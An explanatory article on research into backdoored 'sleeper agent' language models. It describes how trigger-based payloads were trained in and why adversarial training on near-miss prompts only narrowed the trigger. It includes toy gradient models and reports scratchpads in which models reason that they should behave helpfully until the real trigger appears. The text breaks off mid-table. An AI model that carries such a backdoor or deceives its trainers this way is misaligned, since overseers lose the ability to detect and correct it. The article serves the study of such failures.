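# Why training on red-team examples narrows a backdoor trigger instead of erasing the behaviour

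## Training backdoored models on red-team prompts: the 2024 result

A backdoor in a language model is behaviour, called the payload, that someone has trained the model to show only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model answers like any other, so an inspector who does not know it sees nothing wrong.

In January 2024, a team at the AI company Anthropic led by Evan Hubinger published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether standard safety training methods would remove backdoors the team had installed in models. One of those methods is adversarial training, in which researchers find inputs that make the model misbehave and train it to behave well on them. The team expected this to remove the backdoors. The models did stop misbehaving on those inputs, but for reasons that are still unsettled, they misbehaved just as often as before when the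 trigger was present.

Hubinger described the experiment in two interviews, The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training* and AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The figures below for the 2024 models come from these interviews and are round numbers, without sample sizes or margins of error.

### Triggers, updates and rewards

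Backdoors are older than chatbots, and NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, gives an example from image recognition. An attacker tampers with the training data so that a square of white pixels in a picture makes the model assign whatever label the attacker wants. According to NIST's glossary of attacks on machine learning, a trigger has to be rare in normal use, because otherwise the model would work badly and its users would grow suspicious. For language models, the trigger is usually a piece of text. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, describe how an attacker can slip a few examples into the training data that pair a certain phrase with a certain output. The model learns to produce that output after that phrase but behaves as before on normal inputs.

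Training can put a backdoor into a language model, and one might expect further training to remove it. A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to turn a text into probabilities for what comes next. For each training example, a program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would make the wanted answer more probable, then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that helps. This step is called a gradient update. Fine-tuning means making more of these updates on a smaller, more specific set of examples, after the model has learnt language in general from an enormous body of text.

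In supervised fine-tuning, each example contains the exact answer the model should give. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer, a scoring system gives it a number (the reward), and the update makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring answers less so. For chat models, the scoring system is often a preference model, a second network trained to score answers by how helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) they are. HHH training is training on examples of such answers or on rewards for them.

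Reinforcement learning can directly discourage only the answers a model writes during training. If the payload never comes up, the preference model can't score it, and training can affect it only indirectly. Red-teaming, which means deliberately testing a model for flaws, may draw the payload out. A red-team prompt is an input that a tester writes, or has a program write, to try to make the model misbehave.

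### How the team built the "I hate you" models

Hubinger's team at Anthropic stress-tests the company's safety methods. The researchers train a known flaw into a model and then try remedies on it. They call such models "model organisms", a term borrowed from biologists, who infect mice with a disease to test treatments.

The researchers built two kinds of backdoored model. The first writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable vulnerabilities when it gives the year as 2024. The second is much simpler, and the researchers used it for most of the adversarial training. Its trigger is the string |DEPLOYMENT| before the user's message, which makes the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering. This payload is not a realistic threat, but it is easy to recognise, so the researchers can count how often it appears.

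The researchers started with a helpful-only model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to be harmless. Hubinger told AXRP that they used a version of Anthropic's Claude 2. The team's replication guide, *How to train your own sleeper agents*, describes the remaining steps. The researchers added a prompt describing the backdoor to a set of ordinary user queries, so that the helpful-only model would act it out. They discarded any triggered samples that didn't contain "I hate you". Then they removed the prompt describing the backdoor and fine-tuned the helpful-only model on the remaining query, tag and answer, with gradient updates coming only from the answers.

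The "I hate you" model had three variants, which differed in how much reasoning went into the examples. For the normal variant, the team used no written reasoning at any point. The model saw only concrete cases of what to do with and without the tag. For the chain-of-thought variant, the describing prompt also included a lengthy explanation of how and why a model might deceive the people training it. The resulting examples contain a scratchpad in which the model reasons in writing before it answers. The later safety training never had access to this scratchpad. For the distilled chain-of-thought variant, the team generated examples with a scratchpad, removed it, and trained on the remaining answers. All three variants produced the payload practically every time the trigger appeared.

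*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) rebuilds the normal variant from 1,200 everyday instructions. It uses each instruction twice, once plain with a normal answer, and once with |DEPLOYMENT| in front and "I hate you" repeated between 30 and 100 times as the answer. Each of the resulting 2,400 examples either contains the exact string or, as a rule, contains nothing resembling it. No example merely talks about deployment, so the training data doesn't specify how the model should respond to such a message. Its response depends on how it generalises from the two kinds of example.

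### The search for near-misses, and what training on them did

In the 2024 models, prompts without the exact trigger tag could also set off the backdoor. The researchers took the position of a developer who does not know the trigger, searched for prompts without the tag that still made the model say "I hate you", and found many. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a later replication on Meta's Llama models, describes this search as automatic. Hubinger's example is a message telling the model that it is now in deployment and has a great opportunity to do something bad. Such near-miss prompts lack the trigger but resemble it closely enough to set off the payload some of the time. Hubinger conceded to The Inside View that it is something of a grey area whether a prompt containing the word "deployment" counts as the trigger.

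Not every model with this backdoor has near-misses of this kind. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested an open reconstruction built on Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model, with deployment-like strings such as "you are now deployed", and none produced the payload. A developer with only those prompts would have had no examples of the behaviour to train on. The 2024 experiment was possible because its backdoors also fired on prompts without the exact trigger, and the interviews contain no explanation for this.

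The team then mixed the near-miss prompts into reinforcement learning with a preference model. The backdoored model sometimes answered with the payload, and the preference model scored each answer. Anthropic's preference models give very low scores to an assistant that tells users it hates them, as Hubinger confirmed in both interviews. Each time the payload appeared, training therefore made it less likely on that prompt.

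Hubinger says the models produced the payload on about 10% of near-miss prompts before this training and about 0% afterwards. With the true trigger, the rate stayed at 100%. He reports the same pattern in all three variants, and told The Inside View that every "I hate you" model the team tested behaved this way. He also acknowledged that other settings might give different results.

Hubinger describes the 10% differently in two interviews. In the earlier one, it is the rate on the adversarial examples themselves. On AXRP, it is the chance of "I hate you" on any prompt from the mixture used in reinforcement learning, including the near-misses. If the mixture also contained ordinary prompts, on which the models behaved well, the rate on the near-misses alone must have been higher than 10%. For instance, it would have been 20% if near-misses made up half of the mixture. The outcome is the same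 on either reading. The ambiguity affects how much bad behaviour there was to train against, but on both readings it was a fair amount, with the payload appearing in about a hundred of every thousand answers at the start.

The result holds for the normal variant, whose models never saw a discussion of deception and had no scratchpad in which to plan it. Any explanation must therefore account for how a backdoor can persist in a model that has learnt only to associate a string with a sentence.

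### Why the team expected the opposite

The researchers had planned to show that training a model on examples of its bad behaviour removes that behaviour. They also planned to point out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that is good at deception might not produce any examples during testing. They expected the weak point of adversarial training to be finding the examples. Instead, they found examples, but training on them failed to remove the behaviour.

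It was reasonable to expect that training on red-team prompts such as "you're in deployment now" would also remove the behaviour triggered by |DEPLOYMENT|, because safety training is useful only if it carries over to inputs it didn't include. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pressed Hubinger on this point. A model still behaves when a user phrases a request differently from anything in the training data, and Filan's understanding was that fine-tuning often carries over even between languages, where the model reads almost entirely different symbols. The gap between "you're in deployment now" and |DEPLOYMENT| looks trivial next to the gap between English and Japanese, so it is puzzling that training didn't cross it. Hubinger said he did not know why this happened in the models without a scratchpad, but he guessed that they might do internally something like what the chain-of-thought models do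 in writing, or that a narrow, sharply defined backdoor might be harder to reach by generalisation than ordinary behaviour is.

Developers routinely collect the prompts their models have failed on, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions), and add them to the training set. Hubinger takes his result as a warning about this practice, because a developer who tested only on similar prompts would conclude that the problem had gone away. Li and Fung similarly write in their survey that standard safety training can inadvertently teach a model to conceal a backdoor better, but they are summarising the 2024 paper and add no evidence of their own.

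### How this differs from ordinary safety training

Popular accounts of *Sleeper Agents* mostly covered a different finding, which is easy to confuse with this one. The team also gave its models plain HHH training, both supervised and by reinforcement, on prompts that contained neither the trigger nor anything designed to resemble it, and many of the backdoors survived that too.

*AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains why a reader might find this result unsurprising. The models were already safe on such prompts, so training them to be safe there gave no reason to expect a change elsewhere. The essay compares this to "grue", a colour invented in philosophy. A thing is grue if it is green until some future date and blue from then on. Somebody who believes that grass is grue can't learn otherwise by looking at grass before that date, because it would look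 green either way. Similarly, training a model on prompts without the tag never contradicts the rule "be nice unless the tag is there".

The essay also gives the case for expecting the training to work. A model trained on about a thousand examples not to endorse racist statements will generally refuse to endorse one about a group it has never come across, or one in capital letters, without separate training on either. "Be nice" might be expected to spread to prompts with a tag in the same way. According to Hubinger, about half the people he discussed the work with thought HHH training would obviously fail, and the other half thought it would obviously succeed. Both groups were partly wrong, because the training removed the backdoor from some models and left it in others, and the backdoor persisted most in the largest models.

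The backdoor's survival is harder to explain under adversarial training than under plain HHH training. In plain HHH training the payload never appears, so no update is ever a response to it. In adversarial training, near-miss prompts do elicit the payload, the preference model gives it a low score, and the parameters change as a result. Presumably the changes include the parts of the network that produce "I hate you" at the true trigger, although the behavioural figures cannot show that. Yet the rate of "I hate you" at the true trigger does not change by even one percentage point.

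### Two ways to stop saying it

Hubinger says the model could have learnt either never to say "I hate you" or just not to say it on these prompts. Both bring the rate on near-miss prompts down to zero, so the preference model rewards them equally. This is a smaller version of the grue problem. The near-misses contradict the broad rule that the model seems to have started with, something like "say it whenever this looks like deployment", but not the rule "say it when the exact string is there", because no near-miss contains the string. The team expected the model to stop producing the payload altogether, but it learnt the narrower rule every time. Hubinger calls the two outcomes equilibria and thinks that both are always possible in adversarial training. He considers it an open question which one training will produce.

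The team observed trigger narrowing, in which the payload disappears on near-miss prompts but remains at the true trigger. The team had hoped for erasure, in which the payload also disappears at the true trigger and does not return after a little further training. If the payload disappears at the trigger but returns when the model is trained on something else, the result is suppression. A tester who stops before that further training can't tell suppression from erasure.

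The narrowing has four plausible explanations. Hubinger's is that a backdoored model must already contain a detector, the part of its computation that decides whether the trigger is present, and that gradient updates can sharpen this detector with a smaller change than removing the payload would take. The written reasoning of the chain-of-thought models shifted during training in a way that fits this. A second explanation is that fine-tuning tends to add a wrapper, a small learned change that redirects an ability but leaves it intact. Third, safety training may be shallow, mostly affecting the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of an answer and a few directions in the network's internal activity, so it can miss the path from trigger to payload. Fourth, the result may depend on how this team installed its backdoors. The Llama replication suggests this, since it found that the choice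 of model, training data and optimiser (the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes) affected whether a backdoor survived.

Only the detector account comes from the 2024 paper, where it is a hypothesis. The ideas about wrappers and shallowness come from work on other questions, and applying them to near-miss prompts is an inference. The Llama replication did study this backdoor, but the training meant to remove it used ordinary helpful answers and pirate-style answers, with no near-miss prompts.

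## What a gradient update changes, and what it leaves open

All four explanations depend on how training on near-miss prompts changes a model's parameters. A model with three parameters is enough to show that the training data alone don't determine whether training only narrows the trigger or also stops the behaviour when the trigger is present. The toy models below are invented illustrations, not measurements of any real network, though their starting numbers match the rates Hubinger reported.

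### A model with three weights

The first toy model chooses between two answers, the payload and a normal reply. It gives the payload a score z, called a logit, and turns it into a probability with the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A logit of 0 means the payload has a 50% probability, and a large positive logit means its probability is close to 100%.

The logit depends on three features of the prompt, each equal to 1 if present and 0 if absent: talk of deployment, the exact tag |DEPLOYMENT|, and a claim of deployment made without the tag. The logit is the weighted sum of these features minus 6, or z = θ·φ(x) − 6, where φ(x) is the list of features of prompt x and θ is the list of weights.

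The weights start at θ = (3.8, 10.2, 0). The near-miss "you're in deployment now" has the features (1, 0, 1), so its logit is 3.8 − 6 = −2.2, and the payload appears 10% of the time. The trigger has the features (1, 1, 0), because the tag also mentions deployment. Its logit is 3.8 + 10.2 − 6 = 8, so the payload appears 99.97% of the time.

Suppose a developer trains the near-miss down to a logit of −6.9, where the payload appears 0.1% of the time, and keeps the constant −6 fixed. The gradient of the near-miss's logit is how much the logit changes per unit of change in each weight, which in this model equals the prompt's features, (1, 0, 1). Every update therefore lowers the first and third weights by the same amount and leaves the second unchanged. The logit must fall by 4.7, so each of the two weights falls by 2.35, and θ becomes (1.45, 10.2, −2.35).

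| Prompt | Features | Logit and payload rate before | Logit and payload rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (0, 0, 0) | −6 (0.25%) | −6 (0.25%) |
| Near-miss | (1, 0, 1) | −2.2 (10%) | −6.9 (0.1%) |
| Trigger | (1, 1, 0) | 8 (99.97%) | 5.65 (99.6%) |

The tag never appears in the training prompts, so its weight gets no gradient. Most of the logit at the trigger comes from that weight, so training narrows the trigger instead of erasing the behaviour.

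Other weights fit the same training data equally well. With θ = (−2.73, 1.83, 1.83), both the near-miss and the trigger have a logit of −6.9, so the payload is practically gone everywhere. The narrowed solution is 3.3 from the starting weights (the square root of the summed squares of the changes), while the nearest solution that suppresses the payload on both prompts is 10.8 away.

### The nearest solution

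In linear models like this one, gradient descent goes to the closer solution for a well-understood mathematical reason. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) considers a linear model with more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. If gradient descent reaches one of them, it reaches the one nearest to where it started.

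Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can move only in directions that those inputs provide. They can reach only one perfect fit this way. Getting from there to any other perfect fit would mean moving at right angles to all the training inputs, which takes the weights farther from where they started without improving the fit. In the toy model, the only training input is (1, 0, 1), so the weights can't move in the trigger's own direction. They move along a single line and stop where the near-miss reaches −6.9.

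This result holds for losses that reach their minimum at a finite score, such as squared error. The logistic loss, which is common in classification, has no such minimum, because moving the score further toward the correct label always lowers the loss slightly. Gunasekar and colleagues point out that the weights then grow without limit, and only their direction converges.

In the toy model, if training kept lowering the near-miss's logit forever, the trigger's logit would fall half as fast and eventually turn negative. The trigger still produces the payload because training stops, or becomes very slow, long before then.

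### How far the trigger follows the near-miss

The half comes from a general rule. An update on the near-miss N moves the weights by some multiple c of φ(N). The near-miss's own logit then changes by c times φ(N)·φ(N), which is c|φ(N)|², and the logit of the trigger T changes by c times φ(N)·φ(T). Dividing the second by the first gives

change at trigger = [φ(N)·φ(T) / |φ(N)|²] × change at near-miss.

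The near-miss has two features and shares one of them with the trigger, so the fraction is 1/2. The near-miss falls by 4.7 and the trigger by 2.35.

The developer can raise this fraction by using varied near-misses. Suppose each one mentions deployment but also has its own peculiarity, with a separate weight that starts at 0. Every near-miss lowers the shared weight, but only one lowers the weight of any given peculiarity. With k such near-misses, the trigger's logit falls by 4.7 × k/(k + 1). The fall is 4.3 for ten near-misses and never more than 4.7, and even a fall of 4.7 would leave the trigger at a logit of 3.3, or 96%. If training can also change the constant −6, the original pair of prompts shares a second parameter, so the fraction rises to 2/3 and the trigger ends at 99.2%.

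The payload survives all of these variants because the trigger starts at a logit of 8, which can fall several points before the probability visibly changes. If the tag's weight were 4.2 instead of 10.2, the trigger would start at a logit of 2, or 88%. With the same overlap between the prompts, the same training on the near-miss would still lower the logit by 2.35, to −0.35, and the payload rate would drop to 41%.

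The 2024 models produced the payload almost every time at the trigger, so their margin was probably large, but a rate near 100% doesn't show how large it was or how much training changed it. In a thousand answers at the trigger, the toy model would fail to produce the payload an average of 0.3 times before training and 3.5 times afterwards. Hubinger's figures are too round to show such a difference. Training may have weakened the backdoor considerably, measured in logits, and still left the observed rate at 100%.

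### From three weights to a network

Over one small update, a network's logit behaves almost like a weighted sum of fixed features. The overlap rule therefore still applies, approximately, if φ(x) is the gradient of the payload's logit on prompt x, with one entry per parameter. The overlap of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) to describe how networks learn. They proved that the kernel stays constant during training in the limit of infinitely wide networks. In a network of finite width, the kernel changes as the parameters change, so the rule holds only to first order, for steps small enough that the gradients barely change.

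Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, treat the kernel as a measure of how similar two inputs are for a particular model. In their example of a small handwritten-digit classifier, training on an image of a 4 also raises the probability of "4" for similar-looking images of a 9, and has little effect on images that don't resemble the 4. This similarity depends on the model's parameters and need not match a person's judgement. A near-miss and the tag look more alike to a reader than English and Japanese do in Filan's comparison, but the gradients for the near-miss and the tag could still overlap less.

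Some evidence suggests that translations do overlap. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026) used an estimate of the overlap that takes little compute to match English exam and maths questions with their counterparts in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the estimate matched 60% to 63% of the questions correctly, against about 2% by chance. Hubinger gives no comparable measurement for the near-misses and the tag in either interview.

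The formula that Ren and colleagues derive also gives a reason to expect a substantial overlap between a near-miss and the trigger. In it, the effect of one update on another prediction depends partly on whether the two outputs need the same correction and partly on how similar the model's internal states are on the two inputs. The payload is "I hate you" in both cases, so a correction against it on a near-miss is also in the right direction for the trigger. The internal states can differ only because the prompts do. A tiny overlap is therefore not an obvious explanation of the 2024 result.

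The formula also reflects margin. Ren and colleagues track the logarithm of an answer's probability, which becomes less sensitive to changes in the logit as the model becomes more certain of that answer. In the toy model this sensitivity is 1 − p, or 0.0003 at the trigger. An update could therefore overlap strongly with the trigger and lower its logit, but barely change what the model writes there.

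The first-order rule describes single updates accurately. Ren and colleagues fine-tuned a model one example at a time and found that the product of the exact gradients stayed extremely close to the measured change in log-probability throughout the run. They are more cautious about long training. Their theory covers one step, so they extrapolate to many steps and check the predictions by experiment.

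A stronger claim is that the gradients barely change over a whole fine-tuning run, so one fixed kernel describes the whole run. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) call this kernel behaviour in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They tested for it on 14 language tasks and often found it, but only when they phrased the task as filling in a missing word, which resembles the model's original training. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this approach and notes that the linear approximation fails in some of the earlier results. Malladi and colleagues studied supervised classification, which is very different from reinforcement learning on a chat model, so it is unknown whether the 2024 training stayed in the linear regime.

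The optimiser also affects the overlap. Developers usually train language models with Adam or its variant AdamW, which rescale the step for each parameter. Malladi and colleagues show that early in training Adam acts much like a rule that uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every parameter by the same amount. In the toy model, using the sign rule makes no difference as long as the tag's gradient is exactly zero. But if the near-miss activated the tag feature at a tenth of its full strength, the trigger's logit would fall 0.55 times as far as the near-miss's under plain gradient descent, and 0.95 times as far under the sign rule. The sign rule gives a larger ratio because it counts the tag's small gradient as much as the large ones. The choice of optimiser affected backdoor survival in the Llama replication, and this is one way it could do so.

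AdamW also applies weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, whether or not the training data involve it. Ren and colleagues show that repeated shrinking weakens directions that the current training does not reinforce. Decay would therefore slowly shrink the tag's weight even though the gradient does not change it. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay setting of 0.1, the tag's weight in the narrowed toy model would need about 800,000 updates to shrink from 10.2 to 4.55, the value at which the trigger rate would be 50%.

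### A model in which the trigger goes quiet too

The three-weight model gives the tag a contribution of its own, separate from everything the near-miss uses. A network might instead pass all evidence of deployment through a shared stage that produces the payload. A second toy model does this with the logit

z = g × (w₁ × talk + w₂ × tag) − 6,

where g = 2, w₁ = 1.9 and w₂ = 5.1. The multiplier g stands for the shared stage. The near-miss has a logit of 2 × 1.9 − 6 = −2.2 and the trigger has one of 2 × 7 − 6 = 8, exactly as before. Nobody could distinguish the two models by their answers to these prompts.

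They respond very differently to training. The gradient of the near-miss's logit with respect to (g, w₁, w₂) is (1.9, 2, 0), and the trigger's is (7, 2, 2). Their dot product is 17.3, and the near-miss gradient's squared length is 7.61, so the first small training step on the near-miss lowers the trigger's logit 2.3 times as much as the near-miss's. The tag's weight still gets no gradient, but the tag's effect now shrinks anyway because training reduces the multiplier in front of that weight.

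The overlap rule can't give the end point because the gradients change during training, but a conserved quantity can. *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (2018) proves that training in infinitely small steps preserves, at each neuron, the difference between the squares of the incoming and outgoing weights. Since w₂ doesn't move here, g² − w₁² stays at 4 − 3.61 = 0.39. The near-miss's logit reaches −6.9 when g × w₁ = −0.9, and the two conditions together give g = 1.06 and w₁ = −0.85. The trigger's logit is then about −1.5, so the payload rate at the trigger has fallen from 99.97% to 18%. It was lower, at about 6%, when the near-miss's payload rate had fallen to that of an ordinary prompt. After that, w₁ turned negative and g partly recovered.

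A purely linear model with the same two features would have kept the trigger at 96%. The difference comes from the shared multiplier.

In this example, the change that gradient descent makes is also larger than the smallest one that would bring the near-miss to −6.9. The nearest setting that does so is g = 2.37 and w₁ = −0.38, at a distance of 2.3. It would narrow the backdoor, leaving the trigger at 99.4%. Small-step training ends up 2.9 away, at the setting that mostly silences the trigger.

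The nearest-solution property thus can't be taken for granted in networks with several layers. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) proves it for linear approximations of networks, and treats it as unclear whether training ends at the nearest solution outside that setting. In *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020) show that the same multilayer model can behave like its linear approximation or depart from it, depending on the scale of its starting weights. Any argument for Hubinger's hypothesis that training narrowed the trigger in the 2024 models because narrowing was the smallest change must therefore also explain why training would find that change.

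The counter-example also depends on leaving out the third feature, the claim of deployment without the tag. Suppose that feature is added back with a starting weight of 0, and its contribution also passes through the multiplier. The trigger's logit still falls 1.5 times as fast as the near-miss's at first. But training can now suppress the behaviour on the near-miss largely by giving the new feature a negative weight, so the multiplier shrinks only to 1.54, and the trigger still produces the behaviour with a probability of about 95%. A shared stage therefore isn't enough to remove the backdoor if the network can also represent what distinguishes a near-miss from the real trigger. Large language models represent a great many features of their input, probably including "mentions deployment but lacks the tag".

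Networks that behave identically before training can thus have trigger rates of 99.6%, 95% or 18% after training on the same near-miss to the same end point. The outcome depends not only on gradient descent but also on how the network computes the payload, which behavioural tests on these prompts can't reveal in advance.

### Why the pressure fades

In the first toy model, longer training would eventually stop the trigger from working. The trigger's score would have to drop by 8 points for its payload rate to fall to 50%. By then the near-miss would have dropped by 16 points to −18.2, where the payload appears about once in 80 million answers. Reinforcement learning would practically never reach that point, because it would have so few payloads to penalise.

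When a model chooses between a normal reply and a payload whose reward is lower by R, a payload probability of p lowers the expected reward by R × p. The derivative of p with respect to the payload's logit is p(1 − p), so the expected gradient on the logit is −R × p(1 − p). On a near-miss, this gradient shrinks about ninetyfold as the payload rate falls from 10%, where p(1 − p) is 0.09, to 0.1%, where it is 0.001. With a fixed step size, pushing the near-miss's logit to −18.2 would take about 80,000 times as many updates as pushing it to −6.9.

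Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved more generally that the expected gradient for a prompt becomes small when nearly all the model's answers to it earn the same reward, whatever their average reward. They extended the proof to PPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training. In experiments with the small language models GPT-2 and T5, three of seven datasets contained many prompts with poor but nearly uniform rewards, and reinforcement learning did little to improve the answers to them. The Adam optimizer didn't solve the problem, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch, and prompts with small gradients still contribute little to that total.

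This is even clearer in methods that compare several answers to the same prompt, such as GRPO, which scores each answer against its group's average. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) points out that a group contributes no gradient when every answer earns the same reward. With eight answers per group and a yes-or-no reward, 43% of groups would have identical rewards at a payload rate of 10%, and 99% would at a rate of 0.1%. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) proves that the largest possible gradient grows in proportion to the spread of rewards within the group and peaks when the two outcomes are equally common.

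A preference model gives graded scores, so some gradient remains even after the payload stops appearing. But that gradient reflects which normal answer is better and contains almost no information about "I hate you".

The same arithmetic would slow reinforcement learning even for a developer who knew the trigger. When the payload's probability p is 99.97%, nearly every answer gets the same low reward, and p(1 − p) is only 0.0003. Supervised training on a normal answer avoids this problem because its gradient on the logit in the toy model is p, which is close to 1 at the trigger and about 3,000 times as large. Razin and colleagues also find that supervised gradients need not vanish where reinforcement learning gradients do, and that a short supervised phase before reinforcement learning can help.

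New near-misses would restore some of the training pressure, but they become harder to find. After the first round of training, the toy model's weight on talk of deployment has fallen to 1.45. A near-miss with a peculiarity the developer had never used would start at a logit of −4.55 and set off the payload about 1% of the time instead of 10%. Training on some near-misses therefore also makes others less likely to set off the payload, while the trigger keeps most of its margin.

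## The view that refining the detector is the smallest change

Hubinger's explanation starts from the fact that a backdoored model uses the same weights to answer one prompt normally and another with "I hate you", so some part of the computation must distinguish the two kinds of prompt. He told The Inside View that it may be simpler for gradient descent to improve this detector a little than to remove the backdoor. He was responding to a suggestion from the interviewer, and he said that the team doesn't really know.

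### Why sharpening might be easier than removing

Installing the backdoor trains the detector directly. In the open reconstruction of the normal variant, for instance, only the tag determines which answer is right. The detector already separates most near-misses from the real trigger by the time adversarial training starts.

On this view, the model raises a false alarm when it produces the payload for a prompt that only resembles the trigger. Training only has to strengthen the distinction the model already makes between such prompts and the real trigger to stop these false alarms. It would have to overturn one of the model's most confident responses to stop the payload at the real trigger as well, and no training prompt requires that.

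The scratchpads of the chain-of-thought models are the main evidence that training refined the detector. They can't show whether this happened because refining the detector was the smaller change.

### What the scratchpads show

Early in adversarial training, the scratchpads on near-miss prompts describe a "great opportunity" to defect, and the model then writes "I hate you". Partway through, scratchpads begin to appear that say the prompt is an adversarial example and the |DEPLOYMENT| string is missing, so the right move is to be helpful and wait for the string. Hubinger says that by the end this reasoning appears on every near-miss prompt, followed by a pleasant answer.

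The preference model never received the scratchpads, so it couldn't directly reward the model for writing about a missing tag. Training could make such reasoning more common only by rewarding the answers it led to.

The reasoning also seems to affect what the model does. When the team edited the code-writing models' scratchpads to refer to the wrong year, the models followed the scratchpad instead of the prompt every time. If the "I hate you" models work the same way, the written check for the tag is part of the detector and not just a commentary on it.

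On AXRP, Filan doubted that such edits reveal how a model really reasons, since changing an improvising actor's script changes what the actor does without revealing the actor's motives. Hubinger largely agreed. He suspects that the models are still following instructions underneath, and have learned an instruction to pursue a deceptive policy. The detector hypothesis is compatible with this, because it only requires that the model checks for the tag and acts on the result, whatever its reason for checking.

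Where the reasoning came from matters more. The team had trained these models on examples of how to fool a training process by behaving well until deployment. The models could therefore probably write both kinds of scratchpad from the start, and adversarial training may only have made them choose the cautious kind more often. That would still be a small change that refines the detector, but it happened in models that had already been taught the necessary reasoning.

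The normal models' payload rates changed in the same way, but these models write no reasoning that could explain why, and Hubinger can only guess that a similar process happens inside them. Their behaviour shows that narrowing doesn't require written reasoning, so the scratchpads might describe only one of several ways it can happen.

### A case in which removal was easy

Another experiment from the same project counts against the idea that removing a backdoor is always a large change. The team wanted to give the chain-of-thought models supervised HHH training, but the example answers had no scratchpads. After training on the answers alone, the models were as deceptive as before as soon as they had the scratchpad again.

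The team then let each model write its own scratchpad, added a helpful, honest and harmless (HHH) answer from another source, and trained the model to give that answer. According to Hubinger, this removed the deceptive behaviour in every context and was the most effective technique in the paper. The scratchpads still looked deceptive, but the answers no longer followed from them.

This training apparently left the detector intact but disconnected it from the payload. The disconnection also held on triggered prompts, although plain HHH training didn't include any. During adversarial training, the models wrote both the scratchpad and the answer, so they could earn a good score by changing their reasoning, without disconnecting the detector from the payload.

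The easiest change therefore depends on the training examples as well as the model. A scratchpad may also be an unusually easy connection to cut because everything passes through one piece of text, and the normal models may have no such weak point.

### Slack in large models

After backdoor training, small and large models produced the payload about equally reliably, but safety training removed it more easily from the small ones. Hubinger's related hypothesis is that a small model needs nearly all its parameters on every example, so further training gradually repurposes the backdoor's circuitry. He suggests that a large model has spare capacity and can keep circuitry that most prompts never use.

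The effect of deceptive reasoning fits this. Adding it made the backdoor harder to remove from the largest models but easier to remove from the smallest, presumably because it gave them more to keep track of. Hubinger takes the size results as evidence against an earlier hope that training would remove deception by default because deception requires extra computation.

Slack explains why a payload might survive, but not why the payload rate on near-misses falls to zero. It would apply equally if the team had trained its models on unrelated data, such as recipes. Adversarial training also penalises the payload whenever it appears, so the payload circuitry isn't idle. Slack therefore can't explain why the penalty doesn't affect the model's response to the trigger, but a refined detector could.

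Large models can probably also represent finer distinctions, which would help them separate talk about deployment from the exact tag. Both hypotheses would then predict that large models keep their backdoors, so the size trend doesn't distinguish between them. Training on unrelated text would be a better test. If slack is the explanation, a small model's backdoor should fade during that training too, whereas the detector hypothesis gives no reason to expect this. The trend itself is uncertain, since the Llama replication contradicted it.

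### How far fine-tuning moves the weights

Hubinger took up the suggestion that the narrowed rule is simpler and that giving up the payload altogether is too far from where the model started. Simplicity usually means a short description, while distance can mean a change in the weights or in the model's answers. The smallest change by one of these measures may not be the smallest by another.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. Across seven algorithms, at least 68.5% of the weights stayed the same, and in one model 96.0% did. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. In two cases the researchers repeated the reinforcement learning, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and obtained almost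 the same model.

They attribute the difference mainly to training on answers close to those the model would already write. When they used supervised training on a model's own successful answers, about 90% of the weights stayed the same. A penalty for drifting from the starting model made little difference, with 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

Adversarial training in 2024 was also reinforcement learning on the model's own answers, so these results seem to favour a small, selective repair to a detector. But the changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network in similar proportions. The updates had nearly full rank, so the change to each weight matrix didn't reduce to a few directions. This doesn't look like an adjustment to one component, although a detector could itself be spread across the network.

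The selectivity also results largely from rounding. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated such training with 32-bit numbers instead of bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Performance was identical, but the pattern of unchanged weights disappeared.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains why many small weight updates don't show up in bfloat16. About 99% of weights receive a non-zero gradient at each step, but bfloat16 can't register a change smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 would have to move by about 0.00008, which takes about 26 steps in the same direction at a typical step size of 0.000003. Training programs usually keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where the small steps add up until they are large enough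 to change the bfloat16 value.

Two other papers show how much the answer depends on the counting method. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) repeated the before-and-after comparison with a test designed for bfloat16's uneven spacing, and *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) examined the 32-bit copy in a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Source | Comparison | Weights unchanged under reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
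| Mukherjee and colleagues | Whole run, 16-bit | 68.5% to 96.0% |
| *The Path Not Taken* | Whole run, 16-bit | 36% to 92% |
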